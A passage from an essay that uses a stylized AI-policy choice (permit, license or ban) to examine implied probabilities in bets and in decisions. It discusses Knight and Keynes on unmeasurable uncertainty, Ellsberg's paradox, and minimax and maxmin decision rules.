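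The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity, got around this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. Caplan (2017) reports in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the full terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

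Let *p* be the probability that AI ends the world by then. Yudkowsky has to repay with probability 1 − *p*. If we ignore interest, he should take the bet when 100 is more than 200(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 50%. At a real interest rate of 2%, $200 in 13 years is worth about $155 now, and the threshold falls to 1 − 100/155, or about 35%. Caplan should take the other side when *p* is below the same threshold. At a rate of 5.5%, $200 in 2030 is worth $100 now, and even someone certain that the world will survive could reasonably take the money. Caplan himself said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since otherwise he could double his money without the bet.

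Greg Colbourn, who expects artificial general intelligence soon and gives it about a 90% chance of causing doom, has made two similar bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes one of them, in which a donor to animal charities bet him €10,000 that humanity would survive to the end of 2027. The donor guessed that the annual risk of extinction was 1 in 10 million. The bet is consistent with both views, but either person could also have accepted it with a much less extreme estimate.

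In the second bet, made in 2026, Caplan gave Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). At a 2% interest rate, the threshold is about 46%. Yudkowsky could have taken his bet purely as a cheap loan if his alternative was borrowing at 6% above inflation, but Colbourn is paying at least 19% a year above inflation, which few people would do just for the credit. One commenter on the €10,000 bet could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%. Commenters also mentioned the signalling value of such a bet, which gives a pessimist a reason to accept poor terms.

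Caplan adds that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to do this. But someone who puts extinction at 60% still sees a 40% chance of having to repay the debt, and may care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying the years before it.

### What else a policy choice depends on

A bet involves little besides money and time. An official choosing an AI policy must also decide how much weight to give to later harms, very large losses and people not yet born. In the three-option example, licensing costs 4 and prevents a loss of 68 if AI is dangerous. The table shows how the official's values change the probability at which License becomes better than Permit.

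| How the official values the losses | License beats Permit above |
|---|---|
| As in the original table | 5.9% |
| The harm comes in 30 years, discounted at 3% a year | 14% |
| Counting future people makes the prevented loss ten times as large | 0.6% |
| The official squares each loss, to give large ones extra weight | 0.2% |

The last row is a form of risk aversion. If four officials with these values all put the probability of danger at 3%, the first two would choose Permit and the last two would choose License. An observer who assumed that all four shared the original losses would conclude that they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

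Some officials will not weigh losses where they think a duty applies. One may believe that the state must never expose people to a lethal risk they have not accepted, and so choose Ban at any probability above zero. Another may believe that the state has no right to stop people publishing software, and so choose Permit however likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue partly from duty when they say the burden of evidence should fall on those who want restrictions.

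An economist could represent each duty as a very large loss for breaking it. But if observers can add whatever losses they need, they can make any choice fit any probability. The claim that a choice implies a range of probabilities is therefore informative only when something other than that choice determines the losses.

### Does a coalition have a probability?

So far the chooser has been one person, or a parliament that behaves like one. The people in a real government have different beliefs and values, and their joint decisions may not imply any probability.

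If a cabinet's ministers differ only in their beliefs, its decisions may well imply a single probability. Suppose three ministers accept the losses in the original table and put the probability of danger at 2%, 25% and 60%. For any two options, there is a break-even probability above which a minister votes for the more cautious one. The minister at 25% is therefore on the winning side of every vote, and the cabinet behaves as if its probability were 25%.

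Another minister might put the probability of danger at 30% instead of 60%, but think that licensing would cost 12 and prevent nothing.

| Probability of danger | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Permit | License | Ban |
| 25% | License | Ban | Permit |
| 30% | Ban | Permit | License |

Permit beats License by two votes to one, License beats Ban, and Ban beats Permit. A single person who minimised expected loss could not have these circular preferences, so no probability fits the cabinet's votes, whatever losses we assume. The policy depends on the order of voting. If the ministers first choose between Permit and License, and then between the winner and Ban, the result is Ban. Starting with License and Ban leads to Permit, and starting with Ban and Permit leads to License. An outsider using the original table would infer a probability of at least 50%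 in the first case, at most 5.9% in the second and something in between in the third, although no minister had changed their mind.

Unanimous decisions can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose two ministers are considering a license that costs 4. One puts danger at 1% and thinks the license would prevent a loss of 300. The other puts danger at 50% and thinks it would prevent a loss of 6. Each expects a benefit of 3, so both vote for Permit. An adviser who averaged their beliefs and values separately would get a probability of 25.5% and a prevented loss of 153. The expected benefit would then be 39, so the adviser would recommend License, which both ministers reject. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation* that, under fairly mild conditions, no method of combining beliefs and values separately can avoid such conflicts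 without adopting one member's judgement.

The adviser could instead average the expected benefits, which gives 3 and a recommendation to Permit. But an expected benefit of 3 could be 1% of 300, 10% of 30 or 50% of 6, so the average does not determine the cabinet's probability. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved that very restrictive conditions must hold for two people who each maximise expected value to find a compromise that also does so and respects every preference they share. This remains true even if outcomes can be worth different amounts in different states and some method has separated each person's values from their beliefs.

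A cabinet's decision can contradict its published figures, whatever its ministers privately believe. Suppose its official analysis uses the losses in the original table, and it then permits AI. To defend that decision on expected loss, it must either argue that the probability of danger is at most 5.9% or revise the losses. Critics can then examine that probability claim or the revised losses.

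## What did Knight and Keynes mean by uncertainty that cannot be measured?

In 1921, Knight and Keynes each published a book on uncertainty. Both thought that much of it cannot be measured, but they meant different things by this, and neither thought that people who have to act can avoid judging what is likely. People often appeal to them when arguing that a danger has no probability because nothing like it has happened before. A minister pressed to defend a decision to permit AI might use this argument to deny that the danger's probability is either above or below 5.9%.

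### Knight's theory of profit

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Under perfect competition, rivals bid against each other until a product sells for what it cost to make. Profit appears because an entrepreneur pays fixed rates for labor and materials before anyone can be sure what the product will sell for.

Some kinds of ignorance produce no profit. Champagne makers don't know which bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant. If filling 1,000 bottles costs 900 and 100 burst, the other 900 have to sell for 1 each to cover the cost, and the maker treats the breakages as a cost like labour or glass. The owner of a single building can't average out fires, but an insurer can average them out across thousands of owners, who each pay a premium instead of bearing the risk. Competing firms face similar premiums, so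 nobody earns a profit from the risk of fire.

Knight distinguished three kinds of probability by how people arrive at them. With a perfect die, anyone can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. A fire insurer has to count past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few similar decisions exist to count, and has to rely on an *estimate*. Knight called the first two cases "risk" and the third "uncertainty", and he traced profit to uncertainty.

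Knight insisted that a manufacturer deciding whether to expand does form a judgement of probability. He estimates how the expansion will turn out and how likely that estimate is to be right, and he acts on both. He may well express his confidence as a fraction. Knight objected only to treating that fraction as an objective fact, like the chance of rolling a six. His account differs from the usual version of the distinction, given in Econlib's teaching text *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*, in which uncertainty means that the likelihood of future events is "indefinite or incalculable".

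Knight went further about single decisions, where he saw "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". Knowing that one bottle in ten bursts greatly helps someone with thousands of bottles, but someone with one bottle has to treat a known 10% chance and an honest guess of 10% alike. Knight added that sensible people rarely treat a decision as completely isolated, because their gains and losses tend to offset each other over a lifetime. The only exception he allowed was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A government choosing how to handle a technology that might kill everyone is very close to that exception, so on Knight's account the distinction between risk and uncertainty should make little difference to what it does.

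In *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987), the economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued, against the usual reading, that Knight accepted that people have subjective probabilities and used "uncertainty" to mean risks that markets cannot insure. Much of Knight's text supports them. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure businesses against the postponement of a coronation, or guarantee the weather in a place that had no weather records. Knight thought that premiums on even the most unusual policies covered the losses if the underwriters were competent, so uniqueness alone could not explain why some risks are uninsurable. The manufacturer can't insure his expansion largely because its success depends on his own judgement and effort, and insurance would give him less reason to take care, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

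Their reading doesn't fit everything Knight wrote, since he also said that typical business risks are uninsurable because nobody can measure them. His first readers had trouble with this part of the book too. Bhide writes in *Uncertainty and Enterprise* that Knight's student George Stigler admired the account of competition without uncertainty but thought that the account of uncertainty lacked "substantive structure".

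*Risk and uncertainty*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that no sharp line separates the two. Even the odds of a die roll are uncertain, since someone may have swapped the die or wear may have made it slightly uneven. A new virus resembles earlier ones, and anyone would sooner expect it to kill between zero and a million people than more than a trillion. The essay quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser, who compares ignoring poorly supported probabilities to a pilot with bad eyesight closing her eyes. This is a good reply to people who treat risk and uncertainty as separate categories, but Knight had already called the difference one of degree and doubted that we ever lack any basis for comparison. The essay also leaves the harder problem unsolved, because we can be sure that a virus won't kill a trillion people and still have no idea whether the probability of danger from AI is 3% or 10%. A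 choice between Permit and License depends on that difference.

### Probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, treated probability as part of logic. Some evidence proves a conclusion, and weaker evidence justifies believing it to some degree. He wrote *a*/*h* for the degree of belief in a conclusion *a* that evidence *h* justifies. A conclusion is probable only relative to some evidence, just as a town is three miles away only relative to some other place. But once the evidence is given, he thought, the probability is fixed, whatever anyone feels about it. Ramsey and de Finetti, by contrast, held that two people with the same evidence can have different degrees of belief without either making a mistake.

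Keynes thought that only special cases, such as games of chance, yield a numerical probability. An obvious objection was that underwriters at Lloyd's would put a price on practically anything, but he concluded that such a price shows only that a probability is above or below some figure. In August 1912 they charged 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson becoming president, 30% against William Taft and 20% against Theodore Roosevelt. A broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would collect 110 for every 100 he might have to pay out, so he needed no opinion about the election. When the steamship *Waratah* disappeared off South Africa, the price of reinsuring her rose as time passed, fell when ships set out to look for her, and rose again when someone found wreckage. Keynes doubted that figures such as 75%, 83% and 78% were anything but arbitrary within wide limits.

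Keynes's point is very close to the implied-range claim. An underwriter who charges 60% to insure against Wilson's election, and expects to make money on that policy alone, must think Wilson's chance of winning is below 60%. Keynes used the point against people who believed that every probability has an exact value. It works well against them, but it assumes that a price can reveal a limit on the probability.

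Keynes also described two English court cases. In one, the owner of the stallion Cyllene had promised to let it sire a foal for a breeder, but sold it abroad instead. The breeder sued for 700 guineas. The judge said the lost profit depended on too many chances, since the mare might have been barren or the foal born dead, and awarded him one shilling. In the other, Seymour Hicks was to meet the 50 finalists of a newspaper's beauty contest and choose 12 prizewinners, but he did not give one of the women a fair chance to attend. A jury awarded her £100, and one of the appeal judges reasoned that the average finalist had about a one in four chance of winning a prize. Keynes called this rough justice, because it ignored Hicks's taste and the fact that she had come first in her district.

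It was rough, but the breeder did worse. The judge in his case declined to weigh the chances and awarded him about what he would have received if a profitable foal had been impossible.

Keynes thought that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. Someone setting out for a walk sees that the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes denied that rain must then be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. He compared probability to similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles one in blue morocco and also one in red calf, but there may be no answer as to which it resembles more. He pictured probabilities as points on several paths from impossibility to certainty, only one of which consists of numerical probabilities. We can compare any two points on the same path, but often not points on different paths.

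Keynes thought it reasonable for the walker to decide about the umbrella on a whim. But the walker may not need to know whether rain is more likely than not, which is the comparison Keynes said was missing. If getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, he should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, and someone looking at black clouds can often tell that it is.

### How much evidence is there?

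Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Keynes put the probability of drawing white at 1/2 for both urns, but the evidence about the first has more weight. New evidence always adds weight, but it may raise or lower the probability, and it doesn't always make an estimate more precise. For example, if a quantity is probably 5 but could be anything up to 9, learning that it isn't 6 or 7 adds weight but can widen the spread.

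Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts concerns their lack of weight. A 3% estimate based on thousands of recorded accidents and a 3% estimate based on a panel's intuitions differ in weight, but they are the same probability. Both favour Permit in the three-option example, because expected loss depends on probability, not weight. The difference matters when a government can pay for more evidence. A year of research could easily move the panel's estimate above 5.9%, while another year of accident records would hardly move the estimate based on accidents, so thin evidence can be a reason to value research more.

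Keynes saw that people should often gather more evidence before acting, but he could find no principle for deciding when to stop. He was not even sure that the weight of evidence mattered much in practice. If we use the expected value of information, the rule is to stop when further research costs more than it is expected to save. But this rule requires probabilities for what the research will find, and if the subject is AI, there won't be much evidence for those either.

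### Why Ramsey disagreed

The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) reviewed Keynes's book and was "substantially in agreement" with it, but Ramsey disagreed. In "Truth and Probability" he wrote that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and he suspected that other people couldn't either, since they agreed so little about them. Even in the simplest cases, he argued, nobody claims to know how probable "this is red" makes "that is blue". Yet everyone accepted the general laws for combining probabilities, which Ramsey compared to everyone knowing the laws of geometry while no one could tell whether an object was round or square. To judge how far one statement supported another, Ramsey would imagine knowing only the first and ask how confident he would then be in the second.

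The results of the forecasting tournament on AI are difficult to reconcile with Keynes's view. If the evidence justifies one degree of belief and competent people can perceive it, forecasters who spend months on the same question should reach similar probabilities. Yet the median expert's probability and the median superforecaster's still differed by a factor of about eight. Keynes could reply that one group had reasoned badly, since he accepted that people can miss a logical relation through lack of skill, but neither group could show that the other had done so.

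When Keynes reviewed Ramsey's collected papers in 1931, he accepted that the calculus of probabilities is a set of rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent. He also accepted that the beliefs we start from are part of our "human outfit", perhaps formed by natural selection, and are more like perception and memory than logic. "So far I yield to Ramsey", he wrote. But he thought that Ramsey had not managed to separate rational belief from belief in general, and that it was not enough to call reasoning from experience a useful habit. He didn't say that every belief has a number, and scholars still disagree about how much of his earlier theory he gave up.

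### "We simply do not know"

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the previous year, accused economists of assuming that businesses could calculate the future as an actuary calculates deaths. He used "uncertain" for matters on which there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever", such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, or the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. In this sense roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately uncertain.

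People who quote this passage often leave out the next sentence. In it, Keynes wrote that the need to act compels us to overlook this "awkward fact" and behave exactly as if we had multiplied every prospective advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results.

Keynes, an expert on probability, denied that there was any scientific basis for calculating the probability of an event as large as a European war. This is one of the strongest statements of the case against assigning numbers. Yet he also granted that people act as though they had such a probability, which is much of what his opponents argue. A follower of de Finetti could accept both claims.

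But Keynes was describing a pretence, and he explained how people keep it up. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience suggests, they treat existing prices as a correct summary of future prospects, and they copy one another. Because these conventions have so little basis, confidence can collapse without warning.

Keynes's concession therefore covers each choice but not a series of choices. Suppose a government permits AI while everyone is calm, then bans it a month later in a panic, without anyone having learned anything new. With the original losses, no single probability fits both decisions. An observer who took the change as a response to evidence would be mistaken, so the as-if claim is false of such a government.

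The article also describes how people who distrust their own forecasts hold money, even though it earns no interest. Suppose a bond would gain 5 in an ordinary year and lose 20 in a crash. Someone who keeps cash instead, and cares only about the average result, is acting as if the chance of a crash were above 20%. But a person may hold cash simply because they value safety, and Keynes thought the desire to hold money was partly instinctive. He had made a similar point about enthusiasm in the book that the article defends, where he wrote that people used to start businesses as a way of life, without really relying on a precise calculation of profit. The amount they risked would often have reflected their temperament, so an observer could not reliably infer from it what they believed their odds of success were.

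### Small worlds and as-if probabilities

Savage's theorem gives the as-if claim its exact form, but he meant people to apply it only to *small worlds*, a limit his followers often forget. A small world is a simplified version of a problem in which each outcome stands for a future that people haven't analysed. Savage explained the need for this limit by discussing two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the first would mean choosing one plan for your whole life after considering every possible event. He thought this ridiculous, since nobody could do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. He had no general rule for choosing a good small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

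The three-option example is a small world, and its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Its single column for "dangerous" can hide disagreement about when to choose License, because License's loss of 36 in that column could be an average of two different cases. Suppose the loss is 10 if the danger comes from misuse, which a license can largely prevent, and 62 if it comes from loss of control, and the two are equally likely. An official who expects only misuse should prefer License to Permit when the probability of danger is above 4.3%. For one who expects only loss of control, the threshold is 9.5%.

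Milton Friedman, who had studied under Knight, dropped Savage's limit. In the 1976 edition of his textbook *Price Theory*, he rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty and wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. This assumption is useful for predicting behaviour only if its predictions hold, and Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961, using choices between urns, that they can fail. It also does not establish whether the probabilities are reasonable. Friedman was attacking the usual interpretation of Knight, but the manufacturer in Knight's own example did have a probability in mind.

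Other economists, many of them known as post-Keynesians, thought that Keynes's followers had lost sight of uncertainty. G. L. S. Shackle pointed out that Napoleon could not fight the battle of Waterloo a hundred times to see how often the Prussians arrived late. Some decisions destroy the circumstances that made them possible, so no one can make them again. Paul Davidson argued that no amount of past data will reveal the true odds, because people's decisions keep changing the economy and prevent it from settling into stable frequencies. Both arguments damage the view that probability is a frequency, but they do less damage to the view that it is a degree of belief, because Napoleon could still be more or less confident that the Prussians would be late to that one battle.

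Shackle also stressed that people cannot list everything that might happen. This is a more serious problem for the loss table, because an outcome nobody has thought of has no column. An official can add a column for "something else", but would have to guess both its losses and its probability.

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, restated the case against numerical probabilities in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They want decision-makers to ask "What is going on here?" before they calculate, and they have good examples of what happens when people calculate first. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that the bank was seeing price movements of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If the bank's models had been right, nobody should have seen even one such day in the history of the universe, so the exact probabilities they produced did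 not describe the market.

Kay and King also give the example of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was in the house at anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Obama said it was fifty-fifty, and Kay and King think he meant that he didn't know. They may well be right, and more argument over the figures would probably not have helped him. But he still had to decide whether to send soldiers into Pakistan, and he would hardly have sent them if he had thought the chance was 1%. His decision depended on the chance being high enough to justify the danger to the soldiers and the damage to relations with Pakistan.

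### What can a minister say without a number?

Suppose the minister accepts all of this and says she has no probability for danger from AI. Knight and Keynes give her good reasons not to present any single figure as well founded, but if she accepts the losses in the table, Permit and License still tie at a probability of 4/68, or 1 in 17.

The minister may also be able to put bounds on a probability she can't state as a number. Keynes noted that people often place a probability that has no number between two that do. She might judge that danger from AI is less likely than heads on a coin toss but more likely than a double six on two dice (1 in 36). If she wants the lowest expected loss, these bounds rule out Ban but leave Permit and License open.

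If she cannot say whether danger is more or less likely than 1 in 17, she cannot use expected loss to choose between Permit and License. Keynes would let her decide as the walker decides about the umbrella, and the economist Truman Bewley later developed a theory for people in her position. She could choose Permit without believing that the danger is below 1 in 17. But she could not defend it as the option with the lowest expected loss, because that would require the comparison she says she cannot make. A colleague who is confident that the danger is greater than 1 in 17 could still argue for License, without having an exact figure either.

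## Do cautious decision rules avoid implicit probabilities?

Knight thought that anyone forced to bet on a draw from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls would have to treat the two colours as equally likely. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg reported that many sensible people do not.

His best-known example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and each bet pays as follows.

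| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I (a bet on red) to II (a bet on black), and also IV (black or yellow) to III (red or yellow). Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow, with *r* equal to 1/3. Preferring I to II fits these probabilities only if *r* is greater than *b*, so *b* must be below 1/3. Preferring IV to III fits them only if *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*. The *y* cancels, so *b* must be above 1/3. No single probability for black fits both preferences.

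The value of money can't explain the two choices, because every bet has the same prize. State-dependent utility can't explain them either. If $100 were worth more to someone when the ball is black, we would multiply *b* by a larger number in both comparisons, and the contradiction would remain. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because III and IV are I and II with $100 added in the yellow column, where the two bets in each pair pay the same.

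### Is the pattern a mistake?

Ellsberg tried his bets on some leading theorists and gave them time to reconsider. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's axioms, but Savage himself violated them and, on reflection, wanted to stick to his choices. He never published a full reply, but in 1962 he wrote to de Finetti that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say.

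*A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) reviewed 40 later experiments on whether people avoid unknown odds. The share who did ranged from 8% to 93%, with an average of 57%. The average was 51% in the experiments that checked whether people preferred the known odds or were only using them to break a tie.

Some of this may be ordinary suspicion, since an experimenter who fills the urn could save money by rigging it. Oechssler and Roomets had students hammer nails into a board and let rubber balls bounce through it to determine the mixture, so nobody could know it in advance. About 40% still avoided the unknown odds, and about 25% sought them out. *Ambiguity Attitudes* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2012) let people choose which colour to bet on, which makes rigging pointless. Only 8% consistently avoided the colours whose numbers were unknown, while 60% chose as if those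 colours were equally common. In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024), people came to prefer the unknown odds once nobody else knew them either.

The pattern also depends on the kind of bet. In *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison found it much weaker with one urn of three colours than with two urns. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 people and concluded that ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, is "the exception, not the rule". They did find it for moderately likely gains, the case Ellsberg described. A catastrophe from AI would be a loss, and most forecasters think it unlikely, so these experiments are weak evidence about how officials would react to it.

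Even if the pattern were universal, it could still be an error, and Raiffa argued that it is. Suppose a coin toss decides which bet you get, and you can choose between two packages. The first gives you bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and the second gives you bet II on heads and bet III on tails. If you have the usual preferences, you like the first package better however the coin lands. But whatever colour the ball is, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both give you an even chance of $100, so you have no reason to prefer either.

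Ellsberg replied in his doctoral thesis that the coin had changed the problem. The argument does require you to treat a coin tossed before the draw like one tossed after it, which someone who dislikes unknown odds might refuse to do. In their experiment, Charness and colleagues also let people discuss their choices in pairs. Those who treated the unknown colours as equally likely often persuaded partners who had sought unknown odds or chosen erratically, but they and the people who avoided unknown odds showed no clear tendency to persuade each other.

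Ellsberg thought these people were following a rule. They make a best guess at the odds, but because they don't trust it, they also consider the worst odds that seem reasonable. In his illustration, the best guess counts for a quarter of a bet's value and the worst case for three-quarters. If we work back from these values to the weights the person puts on each colour, black gets 1/12 when they are judging a bet on black and 7/12 when they are judging a bet on red or yellow. Each set of weights adds up to 1, as probabilities do, but the weights change with the bet. Ellsberg stressed that such a person doesn't expect the worst.

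### Minimising the worst loss

The minister who can't say whether danger from AI is more or less likely than 1 in 17 might therefore look for a rule that doesn't require a probability. The simplest is *minimax loss*, which chooses the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the three-option example, the worst losses are 100 for Permit, 36 for License and 20 for Ban, so the rule selects Ban. The Lawfare article favoured regulation on the same grounds, that its worst case was the least bad. Ban has the lowest expected loss only if *p* is at least 50%, so a minister who follows this rule acts as if danger were at least as likely as not.

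Her as-if probability rises much higher if someone offers her evidence. Suppose a study that would settle whether AI is dangerous adds only 0.2 to her loss. If the study finds that AI is dangerous, she will ban it, for a total loss of 20.2. An immediate ban has a loss of 20, so under minimax loss she turns the study down. With the study, her expected loss would be 20*p* + 0.2. Rejecting it makes sense only if that is more than 20, which requires *p* to be above 99%. Savage made the general complaint in a 1951 review of Wald's work. He called the rule ultrapessimistic and pointed out that any amount of relevant evidence can be worthless under it.

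The rule's choice also depends on losses that no policy can affect. Suppose benign AI would let foreign companies wipe out a domestic industry, adding a loss of 80 whichever option the government chooses. The worst losses become 100 for Permit, 84 for License and 100 for Ban, and the minister switches to License. She has learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous, and each policy's advantages over the others are the same as before.

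She also relies on probability when she decides which cases to consider. She could add a column for a future in which a pandemic that AI would have stopped kills everyone. If Ban has a loss of 100 in that column, its worst case is as bad as Permit's. She will probably want to leave the column out because that future seems far-fetched, but then she is judging how likely it is. Minimax loss gives full weight to every case on the list and none to the rest, so the choice of cases matters a great deal.

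### Minimising regret

Savage suggested a less pessimistic rule, *minimax regret*, which is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's *regret* in a state is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that state. The best option is Permit if AI is benign, with a loss of 0, and Ban if AI is dangerous, with a loss of 20.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
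|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| License | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Ban | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The rule selects License, which has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 5.9% and 50%. The loss of 80 from foreign competition doesn't affect the choice, since adding the same loss to every option in a column leaves the regrets unchanged. The rule also selects the cheap study, which has a regret of only 0.2 in either case.

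In fact, the rule overvalues the study and recommends buying it at any price below 16. The answer reduces expected loss by at most 10, and by that much only when *p* is exactly 50%. A minister who pays 15 has therefore made a choice that fits no probability. She has escaped implicit odds, but she could have done better whether AI is benign or dangerous. With the study, she loses 15 if AI is benign and 35 if it is dangerous. A lottery with a 62.5% chance of License and a 37.5% chance of Ban loses an average of 10 if AI is benign and 30 if it is dangerous, as Wald's theorem would lead us to expect.

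If lotteries are allowed, minimax regret does imply a probability, but that probability depends on the *menu*, the list of options available. If the government can only permit or ban, the lottery with the smallest maximum regret has an 80% chance of Ban, and its average regret is 16 in both columns. Someone who minimises expected loss would leave the choice to chance only if the two options tied, and Permit and Ban tie at a probability of 20%. Once License is also available, the best lottery has a 62.5% chance of License and a 37.5% chance of Ban, with an average regret of 10 in both columns. License and Ban tie at 50%, so adding License raises the implied probability from 20% to 50%.

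The as-if probability has risen from 20% to 50% because a new kind of license became available. The minister has learned nothing about AI in the meantime, so neither figure can be her degree of belief that it is dangerous.

The problem arises even without lotteries. Suppose someone proposes destroying every advanced computer chip in the country, with a loss of 60 if AI is benign and 10 if it is dangerous. The lowest possible loss under dangerous AI falls from 20 to 10, so License's largest regret rises from 16 to 26, while Ban's stays at 20. The minister rejects the new proposal, whose largest regret is 60, but she now switches from License to Ban. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called such a reversal a very serious objection to the rule. It also lets lobbyists change a government's decision by proposing something they don't expect it to accept.

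The reversal seems less strange given how Savage suggested using minimax regret in his 1954 book, as a way for people with different beliefs to settle on a common decision. Suppose one minister is certain that AI is benign and another is certain that it is dangerous. If the cabinet chooses License, the first thinks it has lost 4 compared with the best option, and the second thinks it has lost 16. Minimax regret keeps the biggest complaint as small as possible. How much someone can reasonably complain depends on what else the cabinet could have done, so it is natural for a new option to matter. On this reading, the as-if probability describes a compromise and need not be anyone's belief.

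The economist Charles Manski, who has applied minimax regret to medicine and public policy, rejects the objection more directly. He argues that a planner has to choose well from the available options, and that consistency with what the planner would choose from other, hypothetical sets of options is valuable only if it improves the result. He points out that Chernoff appealed to his own sense of what a reasonable rule would do and did not show that anyone ends up worse off. Manski also has a natural use for the lotteries. Doctors who are unsure which of two treatments is better can give each to some of their patients and learn from the results, but a government can't spread the risk of an AI catastrophe this way.

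Manski's defence seems adequate for a single decision, but it means the as-if probability no longer counts as evidence of belief. The minister must also choose between minimax loss, which selects Ban, and minimax regret, which selects License. If she prefers License because Ban seems excessive for such an uncertain danger, she is still relying on a view about the probability.

### Choosing a range of probabilities

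Both rules consider every probability from 0 to 1, however implausible. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder form of caution called *maxmin expected utility*. A person following this rule has a set of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected value over that set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for expected value. They kept completeness but replaced the sure-thing principle with a weaker condition about lotteries. If you prefer one act to another, you must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same sure outcome, for instance by tossing a coin. Your preference may change when both are mixed with the same uncertain act, because the mixture may protect you against unknown odds. Their axiom of *uncertainty aversion* says that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good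 as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow both have unknown odds, but a coin toss between them has a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the proportion of black to yellow balls.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions, and some more technical ones, acts as if applying maxmin expected utility to some set of probabilities. The rule explains Ellsberg's pattern because the lowest chance of winning across all possible mixtures of black and yellow is 1/3 for bet I, zero for bet II, 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV.

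Suppose the minister puts the probability of danger between 1% and 10%. Every option does at least as badly at 10% as at 1%, so she compares the expected losses at 10%, which are 10 for Permit, 7.2 for License and 20 for Ban. She chooses License, as if *p* were 10%. At the midpoint of her range, 5.5%, she would choose Permit, which has an expected loss of 5.5 compared with 5.76 for License.

The bottom of her range makes no difference here. If the top were 5%, she would choose Permit, and if it were 60%, she would choose Ban. The critical values are still 5.9% and 50%, as for someone with a single probability, but they now apply to the top of the range. Her choice of 10% as the top is as hard to justify as a single figure would be. She doesn't have to use a cautious rule with this range, either. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares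 several rules for sets of probabilities, including one that judges each option by its best expected value. Under that rule, she would act as if *p* were 1% and choose Permit.

An observer can't infer her range of probabilities from her choices. If she thought the probability was between 0% and 20% but gave equal weight to the two ends, she would rank the three options the same way. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that she chooses as if she held a certain set of probabilities, but that set may reflect her caution as well as her beliefs.

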